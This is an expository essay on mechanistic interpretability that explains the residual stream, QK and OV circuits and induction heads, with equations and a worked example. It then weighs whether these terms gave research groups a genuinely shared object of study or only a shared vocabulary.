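# The residual stream, QK and OV circuits and induction heads as shared reference objects in interpretability research

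## What the residual stream, QK and OV circuits and induction heads are

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Training adjusts the numbers inside a transformer, called weights, until it predicts text well, but nobody specifies the procedure that the weights carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover this procedure from the weights and the intermediate values they produce, roughly as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

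In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, proposed a vocabulary for this work in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They described a transformer as a collection of components that all read from, and add to, one running vector per token (a word or a piece of one). They called that vector the residual stream. They split the attention head, the component that moves information from one place in a text to another, into a QK circuit and an OV circuit. Using these concepts, they analyzed some very small models and found a mechanism for continuing repeated text, which they named the induction head.

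Researchers at universities, at other companies and working independently have since adopted these terms. It is harder to establish whether they use them for the same things. An induction head would be a shared reference object if different groups could find it with an agreed test, so that their results were about the same thing and one group could check, correct or extend another's work. Because a term can spread without such agreement, and groups using the same name have sometimes kept different parts of the original definition, we need to look at the definitions in detail to tell whether the object is shared.

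### From text to a prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, normally of about 50,000 entries. Common words get their own token, and rare ones break into several. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* lists the sizes of the remaining parts for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each consisting of an attention layer with 12 attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer with 3,072 neurons.

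Only attention heads can move information between positions in the text, and only from earlier tokens to later ones. An MLP layer applies the same non-linear function to each position separately.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

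$$\text{softmax}(z)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities at position 7 are the model's prediction for the token at position 8. Every attention head also applies softmax to convert scores into shares of attention.

### The residual stream

In many neural networks each layer's output replaces its input. In a transformer each layer's output is an addition to its input. At any position, then, the vector that reaches the unembedding is a plain sum:

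$$x^{\text{final}} = x^{\text{embedding}} + \text{(all head outputs)} + \text{(all MLP outputs)}$$

The residual stream is this running total, and each position in the text has its own. On his blog *Made of Bugs*, Nelson Elhage, first author on the 2021 paper, compares it to a program's state vector that every layer updates in turn. The stream does no processing of its own, so the 2021 paper describes it as a communication channel.

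The residual stream is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each part and then adding. Since the unembedding is a matrix, the logits are also a sum, with one contribution from each component. *Formulation*, a set of course notes from the Bau Lab (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), gives the derivation. Researchers can therefore compute how much a single head in the middle of a model directly raised the score of a particular next word.

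A late layer can also read what an early layer wrote, however many layers lie between them. The product of the matrix the early layer writes with and the matrix the late layer reads with measures how strongly the two connect. Elhage and colleagues called these products virtual weights. Because of them, we can describe two heads as forming a circuit even though the architecture doesn't connect them directly.

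The residual stream is awkward to study directly for two reasons. First, it has no privileged basis, which means its individual coordinates have no special meaning. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Second, the stream is crowded. A single MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space by reading a piece of information and writing its negative. Because of the crowding, they studied the matrices that connect components through the stream instead of the stream's contents.

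### One attention head, two circuits

Textbooks describe an attention head in terms of queries, keys and values. The head has four matrices. Three of them, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, map $x_i$, the residual stream vector at position $i$, from 768 numbers to a query, a key and a value of 64 numbers each. The fourth, $W_O$, expands 64 numbers back to 768, and the head adds the result to the stream.

Attention comes first. The current position $i$ produces a query, $W_Q x_i$, and each position $j$ up to and including $i$ produces a key, $W_K x_j$. The score between them is the dot product of the two, which is $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$. Softmax over all the allowed positions turns the scores into weights that add up to one. For all positions at once:

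$$A = \text{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)$$

The entry $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. (Working implementations also divide the scores by a constant before the softmax, a step the 2021 paper omits from its equations.)

Then comes the output. Each position produces a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The head averages the values using the attention weights, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and writes $W_O r_i$ to the stream. Substituting each step into the next gives:

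$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij} \, W_O W_V \, x_j$$

$A$ mixes vectors across positions without transforming their content, and $W_O W_V$ transforms the content of each vector in the same way at every position. Elhage and colleagues wrote this as $h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V) \cdot x$, where $\otimes$ indicates that $A$ acts on positions and $W_O W_V$ acts on content.

The four matrices also matter only through two products, that of $W_Q$ with $W_K$ and that of $W_V$ with $W_O$. These products define the head, and queries, keys and values are in that sense by-products of efficient computation. The QK circuit, $W_Q^T W_K$, determines which earlier tokens the head attends to. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes once it attends to a token. Each product is a 768-by-768 matrix, but everything passes through 64 numbers on the way, so it can act on at most 64 independent directions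 out of the 768. Heads can therefore easily work in separate parts of the stream without interacting.

The QK and OV circuits always work together in a running model, but Elhage and colleagues used a thought experiment to justify studying them separately. One runs the model and records every attention pattern, then runs it again, forcing each head to use its recorded pattern whatever its queries and keys would have given. In an attention-only model, softmax is the only non-linear step (leaving aside normalisation, discussed below), so fixing the patterns makes the second run linear: the logits are a weighted sum of contributions from the input tokens, and one can trace each contribution exactly. The first run isolates where heads attend, and the second isolates the effects of that attention. The separation is cleanest in a one-layer model. In a deeper model, an earlier head's output can alter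 a later head's pattern. Freezing the patterns holds that influence fixed, so one has to study it separately on the QK side.

In a one-layer model, multiplying the embedding and unembedding into the QK and OV circuits turns each circuit into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table gives how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token, and the OV table gives how much attending to that earlier token raises each possible next token. Together they produce what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns such as "keep … in mind", where "keep" is the earlier token, "in" the current one and "mind" the prediction. If one head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", its QK circuit links "in" and "at" to "keep", and its OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Because the OV link doesn't depend on the current token, the head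 must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found these predicted errors in their one-layer models. This is decent evidence that the split into QK and OV circuits is more than a convenient notation, since it explains specific mistakes that would be baffling from the model's outputs alone.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one expanded OV table has about 2.5 billion entries. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is no longer a mystery but nobody can hold all of it in mind.

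### Composition, and why induction takes two layers

In a model with two attention layers, second-layer heads can build on first-layer heads because they read a residual stream that the first layer has already written to. *Induction*, another set of Bau Lab course notes (Demidov and Goswami, 2024), distinguishes three ways this can happen, according to which of the later head's matrices reads the earlier head's output. In Q-composition, the later head forms its queries from that output. In K-composition, it forms its keys from that output. In V-composition, the output becomes part of the content that the later head moves.

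A pair of heads linked by V-composition acts like a single extra head with its own attention pattern and its own OV circuit, because moving information in two steps is still just moving information. Elhage and colleagues called such pairs virtual attention heads. Q- and K-composition instead change where the later head attends, an effect that no single head can reproduce.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tested which kinds of composition mattered in one two-layer model. With the attention patterns frozen, removing the paths that run through two heads in sequence made little difference to the model's loss (its average prediction error), which ruled out V-composition as important in that model. The clearest composition was K-composition between a first-layer head that attends mostly to the previous token and several second-layer heads, which were the induction heads. A corrected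 figure, published later, showed more composition than first reported but still showed this link.

Given text of the form A B … A, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next. A and B can be any tokens. One-layer models have a cruder form of copying. In one such model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly raised the probability of tokens that had already appeared. But where a one-layer head copies a token depends only on general statistics about which tokens tend to follow which. The head can learn from training data that "Ralph" is plausible to repeat after certain words, but it can't use the fact that B followed A earlier in the current document.

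In a standard transformer, an induction head needs two layers because of how keys are computed. In the first layer, the key at a position depends only on that position's token and perhaps its place in the sequence, so the key for the B in A B doesn't show that A came before it. To find that B from the second A, the head needs information about the preceding token in the stream at B's position, and only another attention head can put it there. That other head must be in an earlier layer, because heads in the same layer run in parallel on the same input and can't use each other's output. A design that blended each token's predecessor into its key would remove the need for the first head.

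### A worked example

At position 4 of the four-token sequence A B C A, a model has to predict the next token, and the only evidence is that B followed A earlier.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. At position 2 it adds to the stream a vector that amounts to "my predecessor was A". The stream at position 2 now holds two things, the embedding of B, call it $b$, and the added record, call it $p(a)$. Write $a$ for the embedding of A. When the second-layer head scores position 2 from position 4, the score splits into two terms:

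$$a^T W_Q^T W_K \,(b + p(a)) \;=\; a^T W_Q^T W_K \, b \;+\; a^T W_Q^T W_K \, p(a)$$

The first term would exist in a one-layer model too. It depends on the particular pair A and B, and the model can only have learned it from training data. The second term is the K-composition. It is large whenever the recorded predecessor matches the current token, whatever token that is. (The previous-token head has written something at position 4 as well, which would add further terms. The example ignores them.)

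Suppose the first term is 0, the second is 5, and the other three positions, where nothing matches, all score 0. Softmax gives position 2 a share of $e^5/(e^5+3) \approx 148.4/151.4$, or about 0.98.

| Position | Token | Record of predecessor | Score from position 4 | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

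The OV circuit in an induction head copies the attended token, so attending to a token raises that token's own logit. Suppose full attention would raise it by 4. Then B's logit rises by about 3.92, A's by 0.05 from its two appearances, and C's by 0.03. If the vocabulary held only these three tokens and they started with equal logits, the probability of B would rise from one in three to about 0.96.

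The score of 5 is ample for four tokens but would be too low in a real document. With 1,000 positions and the same score, the matching position would get only about 13 per cent of the attention, and it would need a score near 11 to get back to 98 per cent. An induction head in a working model therefore has to score the matching position far above the others. Because the shares of attention always add up to one, the head also needs a position to attend to when nothing matches. In the 2021 models, that was a special token at the start of the text, from which the head copied almost nothing.

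Induction heads can be more elaborate than this. Elhage and colleagues reported that some two-layer models also develop a first-layer head that attends a little further back than the previous token, presumably so that a later head can match on two tokens of context. They also pointed out that models that store each token's position number in the residual stream can produce the same behaviour in another way. An earlier head can find the previous A and copy its position to the current token, and a later head can use that to form a query for the position after it. This version uses Q-composition. Both versions would behave much the same, attending to B and raising its probability, but their circuits would differ. A group that identifies induction heads by their behaviour and a group that identifies them by their weights could therefore disagree about a given head even if neither has made a mistake.

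Within a few months, Anthropic's own researchers moved from identifying induction heads by their weights to defining them by their behaviour. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the first paper had defined the term vaguely and had used it for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They also wanted to study larger models, whose weights are much harder to analyse. They therefore defined an induction head as any head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, both attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raises that token's probability (copying). The tokens are random so that statistics learned in training can't help to predict them. Heads show these properties imperfectly and along a continuum, but a clear subset scored far above chance.

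### What the 2021 paper left out

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) studies models with at most two layers, and its central results concern models with only attention layers. GPT-3, which the paper uses for comparison, has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLP layers. The paper calls its lack of an account of MLP layers a major weakness. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, the attention heads have about 2.4 million weights and the MLP has about 4.7 million, so the framework's main equations leave out two-thirds of the layer's weights. The paper describes the true gap as wider still, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers and nobody can fully understand those heads without them. Freezing the attention patterns does not help with MLP layers, which apply a non-linear function to every neuron and have no attention pattern to record.

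The framework partly extends to MLP layers, which also read from and write to the residual stream. One can still ask which heads feed a given neuron, and a last-layer neuron has a simple linear effect on the logits. But the framework lacked a way to tell what the neurons represent. Attempts to interpret them had little success outside a group of neurons near the start of the model that often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

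The 2021 equations also make a smaller simplification by leaving out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream each time a layer of a real transformer reads from it. The argument for leaving it out is that everything in it can be merged into neighbouring weights except the division of the whole vector by a single number. That number differs from token to token, so the stream is linear only up to a varying scale. This has little effect on the account of a single path, but it makes contributions that pass through different layers hard to compare.

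The paper also reports, without giving data, that large models contain many induction heads, which rely on K-composition with a previous-token head as they do in small models. It leaves the evidence to the follow-up paper.

### Four degrees of sharing

Suppose that two groups both write about residual streams or induction heads. How much they have in common can vary a great deal.

Papers that refer to the residual stream may share only the term. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) borrow methods from neuroscience to treat the stream as a dynamical system, whose state follows a path through the layers. They report that individual coordinates change smoothly across layers, and they note that this is odd for a space without a privileged basis. They have therefore adopted the term and one of its original warnings, that the stream has no privileged basis, but their results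 don't depend on splitting heads into QK and OV circuits.

Groups may also share a test that would lead them to identify the same heads in the same model, which is a stricter requirement than sharing a verbal definition. Saanum (2025) defines an induction head as one that typically attends to whatever followed an earlier instance of the current token. Olsson and colleagues also required the head to copy what it attends to, so a head that attended to the right place but copied nothing would meet only Saanum's definition. Even an agreed test can miss some of what people mean by "induction head". On the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers describe induction heads in a model's later layers that match on something looser than the exact token, and they say that the usual induction score does not track these heads.

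A finding is shared when a second group tests it independently, preferably in a different model, and gets the same result. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) reports signs that some heads match on more than one preceding token. Saanum reports that when the current token has appeared several times before, some induction heads use the tokens preceding it to select which earlier successor to attend to. These may well be the same phenomenon. Confirming this would require checking that the heads Saanum describes work through the kind of composition the 2021 paper proposed, since different circuits can produce similar attention patterns.

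Using another group's finding as a premise is the most demanding way to share it. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) treats the 2021 discovery of induction heads as a milestone, describes the head as prefix matching followed by copying, and builds on the hypothesis of Olsson and colleagues that such heads also match patterns more abstractly. An experiment that depends on an earlier result may expose an error in that result by failing or producing strange numbers. Merely citing the result doesn't test it, and many papers that mention induction heads in their opening paragraphs would read the same if the heads worked in some other way. Readers have to look at the experiments to tell which papers depend on the finding.

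## Three views of what the shared terms achieved

Writers on the 2021 vocabulary or the field around it have offered arguments for three views of what the vocabulary achieved. On the common-object view, it gave separate groups the same thing to study, and their results accumulated. On the renaming view, it connected one community of researchers and gave new names to things another community already knew. On the ambiguity view, one name now covers several things, so results that seem to add up may not. Few authors defend any of these views outright. Most supply a premise, often in a paper about something else. Each view could also be right about a different term. "Residual stream" may be a new name for an old idea, even if many groups have studied the same thing under the name "induction head".

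### A common object

The case for a common object depends first on whether findings about one neural network are worth collecting. The Distill Circuits thread, an earlier project on vision models that Olsson and colleagues quote, imagines a world where every species has a completely unrelated anatomy. Biologists there would have little reason to dissect anything except humans and a few domestic animals. Similarly, if every network solved its task in its own way, researchers would do best to study a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. But if separately trained networks arrive at the same features and circuits, as the universality hypothesis holds, a catalogue is worth building because an entry made for one model will help with the next.

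This argument is about models, but it extends easily to research groups because they often study different models. Anthropic studied models it had trained itself, while outside groups mostly study public ones such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. If circuits didn't recur across these models, two groups would have nothing to compare even if both did flawless work.

Before 2022, researchers already seemed to accept that previous-token heads form in many language models. That claim concerns only attention patterns, and two heads with the same pattern could write quite different things to the residual stream. Olsson and colleagues made a stronger claim about induction heads because they had also analysed the QK and OV circuits. They argued that the circuit recurs along with the pattern, and that the head computes roughly the same thing each time, namely the embedding of the token that followed an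 earlier copy of the current one.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports induction heads in all of its standard models with more than one layer, the deepest of which had 40. The paper's 34 models are narrower evidence than their number suggests, because each was trained only once and models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order. The researchers also couldn't reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers, so they observed the behaviour recurring in those models but extrapolated that the circuit did too.

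*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides better evidence on this point by comparing the circuits researchers find for copying when they vary the inputs. The circuits differed but shared a core of attention heads, and the odds of belonging to that core were 3.7 to 14.4 times higher for previous-token heads than for others. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the standard induction attention pattern were in the core. Heads with this pattern also showed stronger K-composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did. So in models that Anthropic had no part in training, the attention pattern from 2022 and the weight-level account from 2021 identified overlapping sets of heads.

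*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, comes closer to stating the universality claim outright. It says that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but keeps the same core principle: context passes from layer to layer, and the model uses it to retrieve tokens when a sequence repeats. That is probably true, but it is loose enough to cover induction by either K-composition or Q-composition.

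Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what could justify generalizing a finding from one model to another. He considers induction heads unusually promising candidates for this, and gives two reasons beyond the evidence that they recur across models.

One reason is that researchers define the induction head's function in terms of tokens, the units the model works on, rather than an abstract human concept. To claim to have found a sarcasm head, a researcher would first have to decide what counts as sarcasm, and other models might represent that distinction differently or not at all. Identifying the token that followed the current one last time requires no such decision. The function also serves the training objective directly, since tracking earlier sequences is an intuitive way to predict upcoming tokens.

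Trott's other reason is that the operation, though concrete, may extend to something more abstract. If some induction heads match tokens of the same type as well as exact repeats, they could matter for in-context learning and so help explain what models do at a higher level. This reason depends on how directly induction heads are involved in in-context learning, which Trott notes is disputed.

The argument from tokens and training is the stronger of the two, but it doesn't establish that different models share a common object. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, however the model does it. We should therefore expect most language models to learn induction behaviour, but not necessarily through the same circuit. Trott is writing about whether claims generalise across models, and his own experiments concern previous-token heads. He doesn't say that the 2021 vocabulary brought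 research groups together.

Chris Olah, who led the 2021 project, came closest to stating the common-object view outright. In February 2023 he added a summary of follow-up work to the paper by Elhage and colleagues, saying that this work had "greatly clarified and extended" its preliminary ideas. He reported that several researchers had reproduced the general results about induction heads, and that Chan and colleagues had characterised the heads more rigorously using causal scrubbing. Wang and colleagues had described a complex circuit of attention heads, and von Oswald and colleagues had shown that a repeated mechanism like an induction head could learn a linear model from its context by simulating gradient descent. He also noted that induction heads had entered debates about whether neural networks understand anything, apparently because they are a concrete case of a network carrying out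 an algorithm.

The summary also covers the 2021 paper's main failure. Black and colleagues had found that typical neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, and Olah wrote that his team was relieved not to be alone in finding this. An outside group confirming a failure is good evidence of a shared object, arguably better than confirming a success, since researchers have little to gain from repeating a disappointing result. Still, the summary is a project leader's list of work that followed his own project, and it mixes reproduced results with findings of similar mechanisms, which are weaker evidence. Olah also noted that Wang and colleagues had analysed their circuit only on a narrow range of text.

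Later work includes clearer cases of one group relying on another. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026), a linguistics study, examines how language models come to repeat an item in phrases like the one in its title. It uses a set of induction heads that Feucht and colleagues had already identified in Meta's Llama-2-7B and measures where those heads attend. They attended to the repeated item in the relevant sentences and showed no such attention in the control sentences.

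A catalogue of heads, however, covers only the model it was made for. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) introduces a method for analysing attention heads and compares its readings with documented heads in GPT-2. No catalogue of circuits exists for Google's Gemma-2-2B, so the paper could check the method's results there only for internal consistency, not against an independent account. The periodic-table comparison therefore does not hold strictly, because the definition of an induction head carries over to a new model but someone has to draw up the list of heads again.

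### Old ideas under new names

The renaming view draws mainly on a history of the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, argue that researchers use "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- a narrow technical sense, for work that explains a network through its causal mechanisms
- a broad technical sense, for any work that describes a model's internals
- a narrow cultural sense, for work by members of the mechanistic interpretability community
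- a broad cultural sense, for any interpretability research on AI, especially on language models

In the narrow cultural sense, the label describes a paper's authors, whatever they did in the paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe use induction heads to illustrate the narrow technical sense. Some researchers want a stricter sense that would require a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone would not meet that requirement, because one would also have to explain how the model recognises that the text is repeating and how it gets from attending to a token to predicting it.

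According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the four senses arose because two communities met late. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been publishing analyses of linguistic structure in neural models since at least 2016, with their own workshop from 2018 and a conference track from 2020. They studied attention patterns, individual neurons and the geometry of representations. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 while working on vision models, where the dominant method was to highlight the pixels that most affected an output. Circuit analysis was a real departure from that method, but when his group moved to language models in 2021, it entered a field already pursuing similar goals.

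Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, often drawn by worries about existential risk from AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, where many NLP researchers never saw it. Once the two groups began publishing at the same conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were rediscovering known results. Many NLP researchers nevertheless adopted the label "mechanistic" for their own work because students and funders were looking for it. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that the shared label can suggest unity while it "masks a deep division", which leads to duplicated research and limits shared knowledge.

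The 2021 vocabulary could have spread in the same way. If researchers replace "hidden state" with "residual stream" to reach a larger audience, more papers will contain the new term but no experiment will change. The best evidence for this reading comes from Elhage and colleagues, who say that most of their mathematical observations were not new and that others often called the residual stream vectors "embeddings". They saw their contribution as applying this way of thinking to interpretability.

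Saphra and Wiegreffe write about the word "mechanistic" and never call the residual stream or the QK and OV circuits renamed ideas. They also credit the discovery of induction heads with going beyond earlier studies of individual attention heads to explain how a pair of heads interact. Not all the complaints they quote were about Anthropic's work, and one of the sharpest concerned a 2023 paper on reading and controlling a model's representations. So the renaming view has a fairly strong case about the framework but a weak one about the induction head.

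Researchers also disagree about how the clash between the communities ended. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, say that it led to a productive dialogue in which both communities re-evaluated and integrated their methods. Their example is probing, which means training a simple classifier to read information out of a model's internal states. NLP researchers used probing long before the mechanistic community existed, and many people now class it as mechanistic. This shows a method crossing from one community to the other, but it would look the same if the method had only been renamed. Saphra and Wiegreffe are more guarded. They see signs of growing unity in what the two communities study, but say that sharing a label hasn't fully unified them.

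The best reply to the renaming view is that a notation can be worth having even if the mathematics behind it is old. Elhage and colleagues point out that the most efficient way to compute something is often not the easiest way to understand it. Standard descriptions of an attention layer stack the result vectors $r^{h_1}, r^{h_2}, \dots$ of all its heads into one long vector and multiply that by one large output matrix. Cutting the matrix into blocks, one per head, gives the same answer as a sum:

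$$W_O^H \begin{bmatrix} r^{h_1} \\ r^{h_2} \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_i W_O^{h_i} \, r^{h_i}$$

Although the left side is more efficient to compute, since it uses one large multiplication instead of many small ones, the right side is more useful to researchers because it separates out what each head adds to the residual stream. They need this separation to study a single head's OV circuit.

The notation can reveal functions that attention patterns alone don't show. A previous-token head's attention pattern links neighbouring tokens, and only K-composition reveals that the head also helps a later head find a match hundreds of tokens away. Elhage and colleagues suggest that gradient-based methods, which estimate a token's importance from how much a tiny change to it would affect the output, could miss this role too. When an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one position, tiny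 changes in its scores barely affect where it attends. If a position has a share $p$ of the attention, the slope of that share with respect to its score is $p(1-p)$. In the previous section's worked example, where $p$ was 0.98, the slope is about 0.02, against a maximum of 0.25. The gradient would therefore assign little importance to the earlier A, even though the head attended to B because of the match with that A.

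This is a good defence of the notation as a tool for discovery, but it doesn't show that other groups used it that way. Evidence of that would have to come from experiments by those groups that depend on a distinction the older terms left out, such as the one between where a head attends and what it writes.

### One name, several things

One argument for the ambiguity view starts with the 2022 change in the definition of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues replaced an admittedly vague definition with a behavioural one. They then set out to show that the heads that met it worked through the circuit found in small models, and that these heads also served a broader function, completing patterns by similarity as well as by exact match. In small models without MLP layers, the behavioural scores tracked measures taken from the weights. In large models, the link between behaviour and circuit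 remained unproven. The term "induction heads" therefore implies a behaviour, a circuit and a broader function, but a later paper that uses it may have established only one of them.

Even the behavioural definition covers quite different heads. Olsson and colleagues illustrated the broader function with heads from a 13-billion-parameter model. One head, which copied text literally, scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Another, which helped to translate between English, French and German, scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. They suspected that later layers had to process this head's output before it favoured the right word. That is plausible, but a group with a stricter copying threshold would exclude the translation head and lose some of the most interesting evidence that induction goes beyond literal repetition.

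The circuit can also differ between models. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence of the Q-composition version of induction in GPT-2. Anthropic's models couldn't use that version because they didn't add position information to the residual stream. Outside groups have often studied GPT-2 because it is public, so some may have studied a different circuit from the one Anthropic described.

Small changes in wording can also make the name refer to a different head. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe induction heads in passing as heads that search for an earlier A and work with other heads that attend to the token after it. In the 2021 account, the induction head itself attends to the token after the earlier A. The description is one sentence in a paper about terminology, and their argument doesn't depend on it, but a reader who used it to find induction heads could identify the wrong ones.

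In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that words such as "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can refer to different quantities and interventions, which makes results hard to compare across papers. They want every paper to specify its estimand, the quantity that would answer the researcher's question. They also sort questions into three levels, each of which needs stronger evidence than the one before: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether a particular outcome would have been different if something else had been changed.

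They don't discuss induction heads, but their scheme fits these heads well. A prefix-matching score belongs on the lowest level, since it records where a head attends on repeated random text. Ablation belongs on the middle level, because it measures how predictions change on average when the head is removed. A claim that a head was responsible for a particular word in a particular document would require evidence from the highest level. A group that scored heads and a group that ablated them could both report finding induction heads but disagree about which ones mattered, for instance because other heads make up for the loss of a high-scoring one. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports something similar in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, where some heads lost much of their induction score while others gained.

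Joshi and colleagues also discuss explanations that researchers can't distinguish with the available evidence. They compare these to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. The K-composition and Q-composition versions of induction could be a similar case, because a researcher would have to inspect the weights or interfere with the position information to tell them apart.

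This shows that the name could mislead, but the evidence is mixed on whether it has led to conflicting results. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies induction heads by prefix matching alone. It argues that nearly all heads copy to some extent, so a copying score doesn't distinguish them cleanly. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* tried a probe based only on prefix matching and found that it did worse than one covering the whole head. The two papers don't contradict each other, because the first was labelling heads and the second was looking for training examples that promote induction. But they disagree about how much of the original definition researchers can safely drop.

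In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the choice of criterion for selecting heads changed the results for some smaller models but not for the three largest. Heads labelled as induction heads were over-represented in the shared core only in the three largest models, while heads that attended from the point of prediction to the answer were over-represented in every model above 70 million parameters.

### Where the views part

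The three views lead to different predictions on six points. The authors discussed above did not make these predictions, which require some extrapolation from their arguments.

| Point | Common object | Renaming | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of meaning | Groups adopt the definitions along with the words | Groups adopt the words, and their experiments stay as they were | Definitions multiply as the words spread |
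| Agreement of tests | Different tests select mostly the same heads | Older ways of classifying attention heads do about as well as the new tests | Tests select different heads, especially in large models |
| Replication | Outside groups find the same circuit in models of their own choosing | Replications come mainly from within the mechanistic community | Outside groups find the same behaviour, sometimes with a different circuit behind it |
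| Use as a test case | A new method that misses known induction heads is probably faulty | Researchers use induction heads because their community expects it | A method can pass under one definition and fail under another |
| Extension | Later results would fail if the earlier ones were wrong | Later papers cite the earlier ones but don't depend on them | Later results depend on something other than what they cite |
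| The claim about in-context learning | Groups test the same claim and gradually narrow it | Each community argues the question without the other's evidence | Groups appear to disagree because they measure different things |

The terms should spread if any of the three views is right, so counting papers cannot show which one is. That requires comparing how papers use the terms. The counts are also incomplete. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only 23 publications for 2024 when they searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning", and they warn that such searches miss blog posts and researchers who do this kind of work without using the name.

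Replication is more informative, but how much it shows depends on who did it and how far they went. The two replications published alongside the 2022 paper came from researchers whom Anthropic had invited to comment because they were already investigating induction heads. Confirmation from people so close to the original work fits the renaming view as well as the common-object view. It would be stronger evidence if an unconnected group had found the circuit, and not just the behaviour, in a model that Anthropic had never examined.

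Researchers who use induction heads as a test case can interpret an imperfect result in different ways. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) proposes a number, computed from a head's weights, that reflects how strongly the head's attention is tied to the model's position encoding. In four models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, heads with high induction scores tended to have low values, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. The paper attributes the imperfect fit to the fact that induction involves several heads, so a low value is necessary but not sufficient for a head to be an induction head. This explanation assumes that the induction score is correct. On the ambiguity view, some of the mismatch could equally come from the score.

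On extension, *France or Spain or Germany or France* does depend on the earlier work it cites, since its account of repetition would fail if Feucht and colleagues had picked the wrong heads. But it doesn't rule out the ambiguity view, because Feucht and colleagues selected those heads with a sentence repetition task, while the 2022 definition uses repeated random tokens, and the two tests may select different heads.

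The claim about in-context learning is the hardest of the six to follow from paper to paper. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the fall in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. They ablated heads only in small models, and for those with MLP layers they called their evidence that induction heads were the primary mechanism merely suggestive. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* says they found that ablating the heads removes most in-context learning, and doesn't mention model size. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) tests a different quantity, a composite of scores on standard benchmarks. Removing the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer lowered that composite more than removing the same number of random heads did. A benchmark composite can fall without any change in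 how much easier the 500th token is to predict than the 50th, so this result doesn't show whether the 2022 claim, as Olsson and colleagues stated it, holds in larger models, though a supporter of the common-object view could count it as partial confirmation.

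## How far the terms spread, and whether their meanings spread with them

Researchers who adopt a new term may also adopt its definition, or they may only use it in place of a word they already had. To tell which happened with the 2021 vocabulary, we first need to know which words researchers used before it.

### What researchers had before 2021

Residual connections, which add a layer's output to its input, are older than the transformer. Elhage and colleagues trace them to Schmidhuber's group, which worked on LSTMs and highway networks, and to the later residual networks (ResNets). They also note that a ResNet applies a non-linear function to the running total or whenever a layer reads from it, while a transformer's running total is a plain sum. A ResNet therefore has a kind of residual stream, but researchers can't split it exactly into contributions from individual layers.

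The vectors in a transformer's stream also had an earlier name, usually "embeddings". Elhage and colleagues objected that this word suggests each vector describes the token at its own position, whereas they believed that parts of the stream often describe other tokens. In induction, for example, the stream at the position of B also holds a record that A came before it, and someone who thought of that vector as the embedding of B would have little reason to look for A there.

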